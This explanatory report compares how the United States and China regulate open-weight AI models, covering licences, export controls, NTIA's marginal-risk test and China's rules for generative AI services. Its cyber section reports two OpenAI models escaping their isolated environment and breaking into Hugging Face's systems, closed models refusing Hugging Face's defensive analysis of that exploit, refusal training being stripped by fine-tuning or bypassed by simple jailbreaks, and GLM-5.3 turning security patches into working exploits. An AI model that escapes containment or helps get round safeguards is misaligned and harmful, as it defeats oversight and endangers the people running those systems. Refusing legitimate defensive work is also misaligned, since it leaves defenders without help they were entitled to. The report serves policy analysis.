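# How the United States and China govern open-weight AI models

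## Open-weight models and the points where governments can act

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, while the best models overall come from American companies that keep their parameters private. Much of the two countries' AI regulation assumes that a company controls users' access to a model. Publishing the parameters largely ends that control, so a government's options depend on how early in a model's life its rules apply.

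### Weights, code and licences

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine the model's output, so anyone who has the file can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, keeps the file on machines it controls. Customers can use the model only as a service, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM) instead publish their models' weights, usually on Hugging Face, a platform with more than three million public models.

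"Open source" strictly means more than "open-weight". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, asks for adequate information about the data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) meets that condition. Officials in both countries often say "open source" when they mean open-weight.

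The difference limits what outsiders can check. Someone can download and run a model without knowing what data it was trained on, which is why James Landay, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), calls releasing weights without disclosing the training data "open distribution". This practice has become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

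Most releases carry a licence. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone change, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the licence notice. Other developers add conditions. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to it and earn more than $20 million, and GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms, which mainly affect firms with assets and lawyers and would hardly constrain a criminal who has a copy of the model.

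### What a downloader can do

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's staff first tried to reconstruct the attack with closed models, Claude Opus and Fable. These refused much of the work because their safeguards treated the analysis of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) like an attack. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), the staff then got the information they needed from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, in a version that Nvidia had compressed. The sensitive data also stayed on Hugging Face's own systems, as American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* stresses.

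When a customer uses a model through an API, the provider decides which requests the model answers, and the customer has to send data to the provider's machines. The customer also cannot compress the model, retrain it or keep an old version after the provider withdraws it.

Open weights also let an attacker get around a model's safeguards. The developer of a closed model can train it to decline harmful requests and surround it with filters, monitoring and account bans. The filters, monitoring and bans work only while every request passes through the developer's systems, so they stop working when somebody else runs the weights. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can weaken or remove them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced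 models, describes refusal training as often easily reversible for anyone with the weights.

Publication is also permanent. If a closed model has a dangerous flaw, its developer can correct it for all users at once or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the original page and publish a safer version, but people who already have copies can still share them and run them unmonitored, and the developer will usually not learn what they do.

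Some recent open-weight models can be misused with little tampering. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky cybersecurity and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the successor model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison because it sells a competing closed product, but AISI, which sells no competing product, also found its tests of open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". Weak safeguards at launch are partly the developer's choice. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 to refuse more, which would have made misuse harder but given Z.ai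 no way to stop it later.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the research group's running list of findings, includes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws.

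### The case for publishing weights

Price is the most measurable benefit of open-weight models, although the saving depends on which models are compared. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from what users pay. Cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. On the same measure, the figures were $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. American Action Forum cites a study that found the average price of closed models to be six times that of open ones. The discount is smaller among the best models. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the best closed one.

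Organisations also choose open-weight models for privacy and control over data. A hospital or bank can run one on its own servers without sharing its records with the supplier. The telecommunications company AT&T uses open models, some of them Chinese, for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80%. It cites cost, control over data and choice of supplier as its reasons. Brookings adds speed and reliability, since a vehicle or rescue drone that carries its own model does not have to wait for a distant data centre or depend on a connection to it.

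Open weights let researchers examine the inside of a model, which some safety research requires, including part of AISI's own. Brookings argues that open models can be the basis of more secure systems because anyone may examine them. That argument is stronger for ordinary software, where an expert can read the code, than for a file of several hundred billion numbers produced from secret training data. As Landay complains, researchers who have only the weights can't study how the data shaped the model's behaviour.

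Supporters also argue that open weights help competition. If a few companies hold all the capable models, they decide who gets access and at what price, and they may also come to shape regulation. Published weights let new firms adapt a strong model without paying to train one.

The last benefit is independence from a supplier and its government. In 2026 a US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, and customers everywhere lost access at once. Users who have downloaded a model cannot lose it this way, but their independence covers only the version they have. An American company that builds its products on Qwen still relies on Alibaba for the next version, and American Action Forum lists this kind of dependence among the concerns in Washington.

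Much of the dispute is about what analysts call marginal risk, which is how much harm a release makes possible beyond what closed models, older open models and other tools already allow. A list of dangers or benefits does not provide this comparison.

### From chips to use

Providing an AI model involves several stages, from making the chips to answering a user's request, and a government can regulate whoever is responsible for each one.

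| Stage | Who is there to bind | Kinds of rule that can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chipmakers, cloud companies | Export licences for hardware |
| Training | The developer | Reporting and safety duties above a compute threshold |
| Before release | The developer | Testing, advance notice, approval |
| Release | The developer | Export licences for weights, conditions on publication |
| Hosting | Model platforms, cloud and chatbot services | Removal orders, registration of public services |
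| Download and adaptation | Businesses, public bodies | Bans on named suppliers, purchasing rules |
| Use | Anyone with a copy | Criminal law, liability for harm |

Four agencies do much of this work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls, which can cover chips, weights or dealings with named foreign companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, evaluates AI models. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) manages technology exports with the Ministry of Science and Technology, so its rules apply when a technology leaves the country. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of AI services for the Chinese public, so it acts at the hosting stage.

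The early stages are easier to police because few companies can make advanced chips or train a leading model. National borders also matter most at these stages. American law can hardly require Z.ai to submit a model for approval in Washington, so CAISI often gets access to a Chinese open-weight model only after its release, when anyone can download it. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 this way and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still well behind the best closed American models.

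A developer or a government can change its mind about releasing a model's weights only until they are public. Z.ai made some use of the period before release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. During such a period, the developer can still monitor what its partners do, correct the model and cut off a customer's access. Z.ai no longer had those options by late September, when the weights were public.

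Copies of open-weight models multiply quickly on the one platform that handles most downloads, so hosting is a harder place for governments to intervene than it looks. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. One of them, a community that prepares models for home computers, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. The version of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in its investigation came from Nvidia, so an order against Z.ai's page would not have removed it.

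Governments still have some control over how the largest open-weight models are used, because few people have the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, and few people own machines with enough memory to run it well. Most users will rent it from a cloud service that a regulator can find. This control weakens over time as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models.

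### Measuring training compute

Rules for the training stage need a way to separate the few very large models from the rest. Legislators often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, because a developer can estimate it before the work begins. The rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, each active parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

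A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active at a time, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). If a model of this design trained on, say, 15 trillion tokens, its estimated training compute would be 6 × 37 billion × 15 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover the model, which would need about thirty times as much training compute to qualify. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would overstate the compute about eighteenfold.

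The measure has weaknesses that matter for open-weight models in particular. Outsiders can count the parameters in a published file but not the training tokens, so regulators depend on the developer to disclose that number. Compute is also only an indirect measure of what a model can do. A company can obtain a capable model with far less computation than the original took by fine-tuning someone else's model or by training its own on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

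### How far open models trail

Most estimates measure the gap between open and closed models in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on an index of many tests and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

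A figure like this grows by one day each day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Averages are steadier. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its own index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Raschka's figures for individual releases show no steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

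The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, found that GLM-5.3 performed about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI tested GLM-5.2 in the summer and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, but warned that open models might not soon repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026. Z.ai's launch figures were more flattering. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came behind both on a second test, which requires working exploits. The broader comparisons by Epoch AI and AISI are the better guide, since a developer can choose which results to announce.

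Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for questions they have seen. All these figures count from a closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

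### Who publishes and who builds

Adoption has shifted towards Chinese models faster than the capability scores alone would suggest. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The Chinese share of new derivative models (those fine-tuned or otherwise adapted from an existing model) rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

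Other counts give smaller shares because they include more kinds of model. Longpre and colleagues covered 851,000 models, including image generators, and counted at most one download per user per day. They found that, among models less than a year old, China had 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and the United States had 15.8%. More than half of the downloads were of models from individuals and international communities that they did not assign to a country. Hugging Face's spring review of the platform (2026) put the Chinese share at 41%, and *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) still quoted that figure in August.

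Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese lead, but counts of its derivatives vary widely by source. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. Hugging Face's report that month counted 151,448, with Google second at 82,506, according to figures reproduced by Constellation Research. On 30 November, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) raised the Qwen count to over 170,000, as reported in China by 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba also claims 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million Qwen downloads on Hugging Face in February 2026, a busy month, and six months at that rate would be less than a third of Alibaba's total.

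Downloads are weak evidence of use. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of customers may download a large one once. Lambert and Brand found that models under 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads they tracked, and that six small Qwen models were downloaded as many times in February 2026 as all the models from six rival developers combined. Derivatives are better evidence of dependence, because somebody has chosen to build on the original. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article on Hugging Face's August report. Many of these adaptations were versions compressed or converted for particular chips. Nvidia and AMD, which make such chips,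 published more new models on Hugging Face in 2026 than any other company.

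## How American policy moved from monitoring to promoting open weights

Since 2023, American officials have declined three times to stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, each time for a different reason. In July 2024 the Commerce Department found too little evidence of harm to justify restrictions. In January 2025 it placed export controls on the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks. By July 2025 the White House was asking for more American open models because it wanted other countries to build on them.

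### The 2023 order and the marginal-risk test

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI. It required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests and how they protected the weights. Biden ordered only a study of models whose weights anyone could download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, conducted the study. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July.

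The study covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. Biden's order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. The minimum size soon became outdated. NTIA pointed out that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, yet only the older model was large enough to meet the definition.

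For each risk, NTIA asked how much publishing the weights would add. It called a risk marginal only if all of these conditions held:

1. The risk is greater when the weights are public than when the same kind of model stays closed.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. The risk comes from future releases and goes beyond what models already available for download make possible.

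Publishing the weights of a new model that writes convincing phishing emails adds no phishing risk if criminals can get equally good emails from a closed model or a much smaller one. If last year's open model can also write them, withholding the new model's weights protects no one, because no one can recall weights that are already public.

NTIA measured benefits in the same way. It also warned against misreading the test to mean that publishing an unsafe system is wise because equally unsafe ones already exist.

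### The evidence in 2024

NTIA concluded that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than the information already on the internet. It also doubted that information was the main obstacle, since someone with a design for a pathogen or chemical agent still needs materials, laboratory equipment and the skill to use them. NTIA thought this might change for models that were trained on confidential data or were much better at reasoning through many steps. It was also concerned about biological design tools, which can propose new molecules or organisms, though many were too small to meet the order's definition.

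The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. Attackers might find it easier to fine-tune an open model than to get around a closed model's safeguards, and NTIA cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped criminals steal employees' login details. But attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, a standard kit for breaking into systems, and might not bother to switch. NTIA thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing. Defenders could also benefit by training open models on their own sensitive security data.

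The *Geopolitical Considerations* chapter of the same NTIA study dealt with rival states. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to slow rivals' military AI, but a rival that downloads an American model gets the result of the computing used to train it without needing the chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had already copied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models. But countries with access to good American open models might have less reason to use rivals' models. NTIA could not say how large either effect was.

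That chapter assumed that American open models were ahead of most foreign models, including closed ones. The assumption was reasonable in mid-2024, but by the first half of 2026 American organisations were building most of their large open models on Chinese ones.

### When NTIA would restrict weights

NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule out future ones. It added that a ban would cut off much of the evidence, since researchers learn about open models by studying them. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one.

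NTIA acknowledged a weakness in this advice. Researchers mostly test models that are already public, so proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release. NTIA proposed testing the best closed models first and treating the results as a forecast for open ones. It called the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one the "policymaking runway". In 2026 this gap was only a few months, which left an agency very little time to run tests, choose a measure and write a rule. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of these risks.

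NTIA would consider restricting weights once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Officials would first have to ask whether another measure, such as limits on dangerous materials, would work better. They would also need legal authority, and any restriction would have to survive constitutional challenge. The options included banning all public access, allowing a model to be offered only as a hosted service, and limiting access to approved users. The government could also require platforms such as Hugging Face to keep restricted weights off their sites.

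An appendix shows how officials might apply such thresholds to the risk that AI helps a domestic attacker build a weapon. Its grid combines how much education the attacker would still need with how hard the materials are to buy. If the model helps only people with a specialised doctorate, restricting weights is never an option. If it helps someone with a specialised master's degree, restricting weights is an option unless the materials come only from heavily regulated suppliers. If it helps a hobbyist or an average adult, restricting weights is an option however hard the materials are to buy. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate a method and left the real thresholds to specialists.

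### The Diffusion Rule and entry 4E091

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the first American export control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly covered chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technologies that may need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. China's draft export controls of October 2026 use the same figure.

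BIS argued that advanced models would help malicious actors build weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. It also thought the models could improve healthcare, education and food supply if trustworthy organisations ran them securely. Its rule therefore tried to control who held the model weights. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could move controlled weights abroad without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Most other transfers needed a licence.

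The operative text, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), set conditions for storing the weights abroad. The weights had to be stored on machines that held no other organisation's data. If someone could extract them through an interface within six months, the operator had to replace general access with a narrow, carefully reviewed API. The control also applied to foreign developers. If a company trained a model above the threshold in a data centre with controlled American-designed chips, the model's weights came under American law wherever the data centre was.

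None of this applied to a developer that published its weights. The main reason is that the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, do not cover unclassified technology or software that is "published", meaning that anyone can obtain it and is free to pass it on. A paper in a journal, a talk at an open conference and a file on a public website all qualify. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that entry 4E091 explicitly repeated this exclusion, and counts Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen among the models that benefit from it.

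BIS could have kept some control over published model weights, as it had earlier done for published encryption software and files for 3D-printing gun parts. It chose not to, reasoning that the economic and social benefits of free publication "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" allowed for a later change, as NTIA's advice had.

It seems odd that a developer would need a licence to send a controlled file to one customer in China but not to post the same file for everyone, including that customer. The essay concludes that exemptions like this made the rule largely symbolic. That conclusion is too strong for closed models, because the control was meant to keep unpublished files from being diverted, and their owners had commercial reasons not to publish them. But the rule could not stop a developer from publishing an equally powerful model.

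Open models also determined which closed models needed a licence. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that entry 4E091 exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. BIS saw little point in controlling a model when a better one was free to download. The exemption made no difference in January 2025 because Llama 3.1, the largest American open model at the time, had been trained with only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold stayed at 10²⁶. If a company had later published a leading model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt. Companies could work out for themselves whether their models qualified for the exemption or ask BIS to decide.

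This adjustment depended on how much compute was used to train open models, although the reason for it was how capable they were. An open model that matched the best closed models with far less training compute would not raise the threshold, so BIS would keep controlling closed models that were no more capable than one anyone could download for free. DeepSeek-R1, released a week after the announcement, showed that this was a practical problem.

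### Eighteen months from rescission to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it with a simpler one. The agency complained that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Those complaints concerned the rule as a whole, especially chips. The announcement changed nothing for developers of open weights, which were already exempt.

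In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The Commerce Department had said in a document that it "initiated" a rescission, and on its website the next day that it "announced" one, but it had not taken the steps needed to repeal a regulation. GAO also decided that the department's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

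A new BIS rule on chips took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule restored earlier licence requirements for chips and added new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies there. Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026) describes the same exemption and reports that BIS has formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The repeal came eighteen months after BIS announced it, and open-weight models went through several generations in that time.

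### The Action Plan of July 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and three days later told his advisers to write an AI plan. The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July. NTIA had asked what harm American open models might do, but the White House was more concerned about the rest of the world building on other countries' models. It argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. It wanted the United States to have leading open models based on American values, but left each developer to decide whether to release its models.

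For open models, the White House recommended that federal agencies:

- help create a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can buy it without long contracts with the largest cloud companies;
- work with technology companies to give researchers more computing power, models, data and software through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme;
- prepare a permanent organisation to run NAIRR;
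- publish a new national strategy for AI research and development;
- bring businesses and other groups together, under NTIA's leadership, to increase the use of open models by small and medium-sized companies.

These measures mainly make it cheaper to build and use open models. They neither require companies to publish weights nor pay them to do so. Some monitoring continued, because the White House also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. NTIA's monitoring had been meant to determine when weights should be restricted, but the White House set no threshold at which CAISI's results would lead to a restriction. NTIA, which had studied the risks a year earlier, now had to promote adoption.

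In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, to develop fully open models for scientific research. The foundation also asked for proposals to run a permanent NAIRR operations centre. A year later the White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary framework for testing advanced AI, Park (2026) reported in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*.

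American companies have released more open models since the plan, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Ergo, though they might have done so without it. As of December 2026, the United States has not achieved the plan's main aim of having the leading open models, because Ergo still trails China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### When small risks add up

The marginal-risk test works well for a single release because it makes officials ask what a ban would actually prevent and stops them from treating an open model more harshly than a closed model or an older tool that does the same damage. Problems arise when they apply it to one release after another.

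The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existed just before it. These increases add up, so a government that allows every release below some limit on marginal risk can let total risk grow by almost that limit with each release. Suppose, hypothetically, that officials accept any model that adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack. Thirty such models could together add almost thirty points.

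Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. A developer can point to a competitor's model from last month and argue, correctly, that its own adds little risk. Closed models raise the baseline too, because NTIA's test compares open models with them, and the best closed models are usually a few months ahead. The floating threshold in entry 4E091 applied the same logic in law, since each more heavily trained open model at the frontier would have freed more closed models from control. Increases in the baseline are hard to undo. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that existing governance is not equipped for open models that are rapidly catching up with closed ones and that nobody can recall.

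Defenders of the test reply that restricting a release can prevent only the harm that release would add. If people can already download a model that finds software flaws, banning a slightly better one leaves attackers nearly as capable as before and deprives everyone else of the better model. The accumulated risk is real, but it has to be addressed at a later stage, for instance by repairing software faster or controlling dangerous materials more tightly. Defensive uses can also accumulate, so a release may lower the total risk.

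The marginal-risk approach had broad support in 2024. The notes to NTIA's *Background* chapter quote more than a dozen submissions in favour of it. Meta and Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, supported it, but so did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and several civil-society groups. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, wanted officials to also compare large open models with smaller ones, because smaller models can carry similar risks and are much harder to contain. GitHub, a platform for sharing software, wrote that the evidence did not support government restrictions.

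The defenders' argument holds for a single release that changes little, but it is weaker as a guide for a government that expects many more releases and is choosing a policy for all of them. NTIA's third condition allows officials to assess a future set of models, so they could compare everything they expect over the next two years with a baseline fixed today. The indicators in NTIA's weapons example also capture the combined effect of many small steps, because they measure levels, such as how much education an attacker still needs. A threshold based on such a level helps only if officials test early enough to act before open models reach it. In 2024 NTIA thought phishing might be the main near-term cyber risk, but by October 2026 GLM-5.3 was producing working exploits for Firefox.

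An American limit would also do less now than it would have in 2024. NTIA warned then that restrictions on weights depend heavily on other countries' cooperation, and as of December 2026 the best open-weight models come from China. If a limit applied only to American developers, each Chinese release would still raise the baseline. That is a good argument against a purely American limit, but not against one that both governments enforced.

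## DeepSeek-R1 and China's rules for generative AI services

On 20 January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Its performance and efficiency surprised investors, and Nvidia soon suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a brief from Stanford HAI and the university's DigiChina project.

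DeepSeek offered R1 to the public as a chatbot and an API, and it also published the weights. Under Chinese law, running the chatbot came with duties on training data, political content and registration with the regulator, but the same rules barely covered publishing the weights.

### Duties of a chatbot provider

CAC and six other agencies issued China's main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, and they took effect that August. The Measures apply to any person or organisation that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not apply to a company or university that develops a model or uses one internally, as long as it offers no service to the public.

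A provider is legally responsible for what its model generates, much as a website is for what it publishes. The content must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and must not encourage separatism, harm the nation's image or incite people to overthrow the socialist system. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the problem and report to the authorities. All providers must use lawfully obtained data and foundation models, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend its service.

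Article 17 adds two duties for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits almost any popular chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and separately file the generative AI service with CAC's provincial office.

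By the end of 2024, three weeks before R1 came out, 302 services had completed the generative AI filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) listed DeepSeek among those that had filed by 31 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert put the total at 796 by the end of February 2026. The separate algorithm registry is much larger. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 3,739 generative tools there in April 2025 and estimated that CAC was approving 250 to 300 more each month.

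### The tests behind a filing

A provider that files has to submit a safety assessment. When R1 came out, the standard for the assessment was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is the national cybersecurity standards committee, which CAC oversees. The provider could hire an outside firm to run the tests or run them itself, in which case its senior managers had to sign the report.

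| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions for each of three checking methods | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
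| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, including separatism and harm to the country's image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

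The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing the assessment by making its model refuse every question about China. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a general chatbot must be able to discuss these subjects in a way the assessors accept.

None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Under the standard, providers should pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that can deceive people or copy itself, but there is no test or pass mark for any of these dangers, so a model could pass every test in the standard and still be useful to an attacker. These dangers most concerned NTIA when it studied open weights in the same year.

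A successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same 31 risks and pass marks. DeepSeek helped draft it.

Providers also have to label what their models produce. The Interim Measures already required labels on generated images and video. Since 1 September 2025, separate rules have also required visible notices on several kinds of content, including text, and hidden labels in each file's metadata. These rules apply to companies that run online services. Someone who runs R1 on a private computer gets text without a label unless the software adds one.

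### Whether publishing the weights counts as a service

The Interim Measures have no exemption for open models and no article on publishing weights. They apply to a publisher only if posting the weights amounts to providing a generative AI service to the public.

The wording of the Measures suggests that they do not apply to a company that only posts weights. They cover the use of AI to provide a service that generates content, and such a company generates nothing for the people who download its weights. Many of the duties also make sense only for a running service. A provider has to sign agreements with registered users, keep the service stable, act against users who break the law and stop illegal output, and DeepSeek cannot do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machine.

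The rules could be read more strictly. The Measures define a provider as someone who offers services through APIs "and other means", which a regulator could interpret broadly. Older rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, speech, images and video, also require some companies that give technical support to such services to file their algorithms, as 解, 任 and 周 explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). A developer under contract to supply a model for someone else's chatbot could well be a technical supporter, but this is harder to argue when a stranger has simply downloaded the developer's model.

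The rules can apply to a model that runs on the user's own device. In July 2026 CAC announced that seven generative AI services on phones had completed their filings, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly review by the law firm 植德律师事务所. The 2025 national standard requires such services to start through an official channel, check their output against a list of keywords, keep logs and receive security updates. A phone maker can meet these requirements because it stays connected to the devices it sells, but the publisher of a model file has no such connection, which is another reason to think the rules were not written for publishers.

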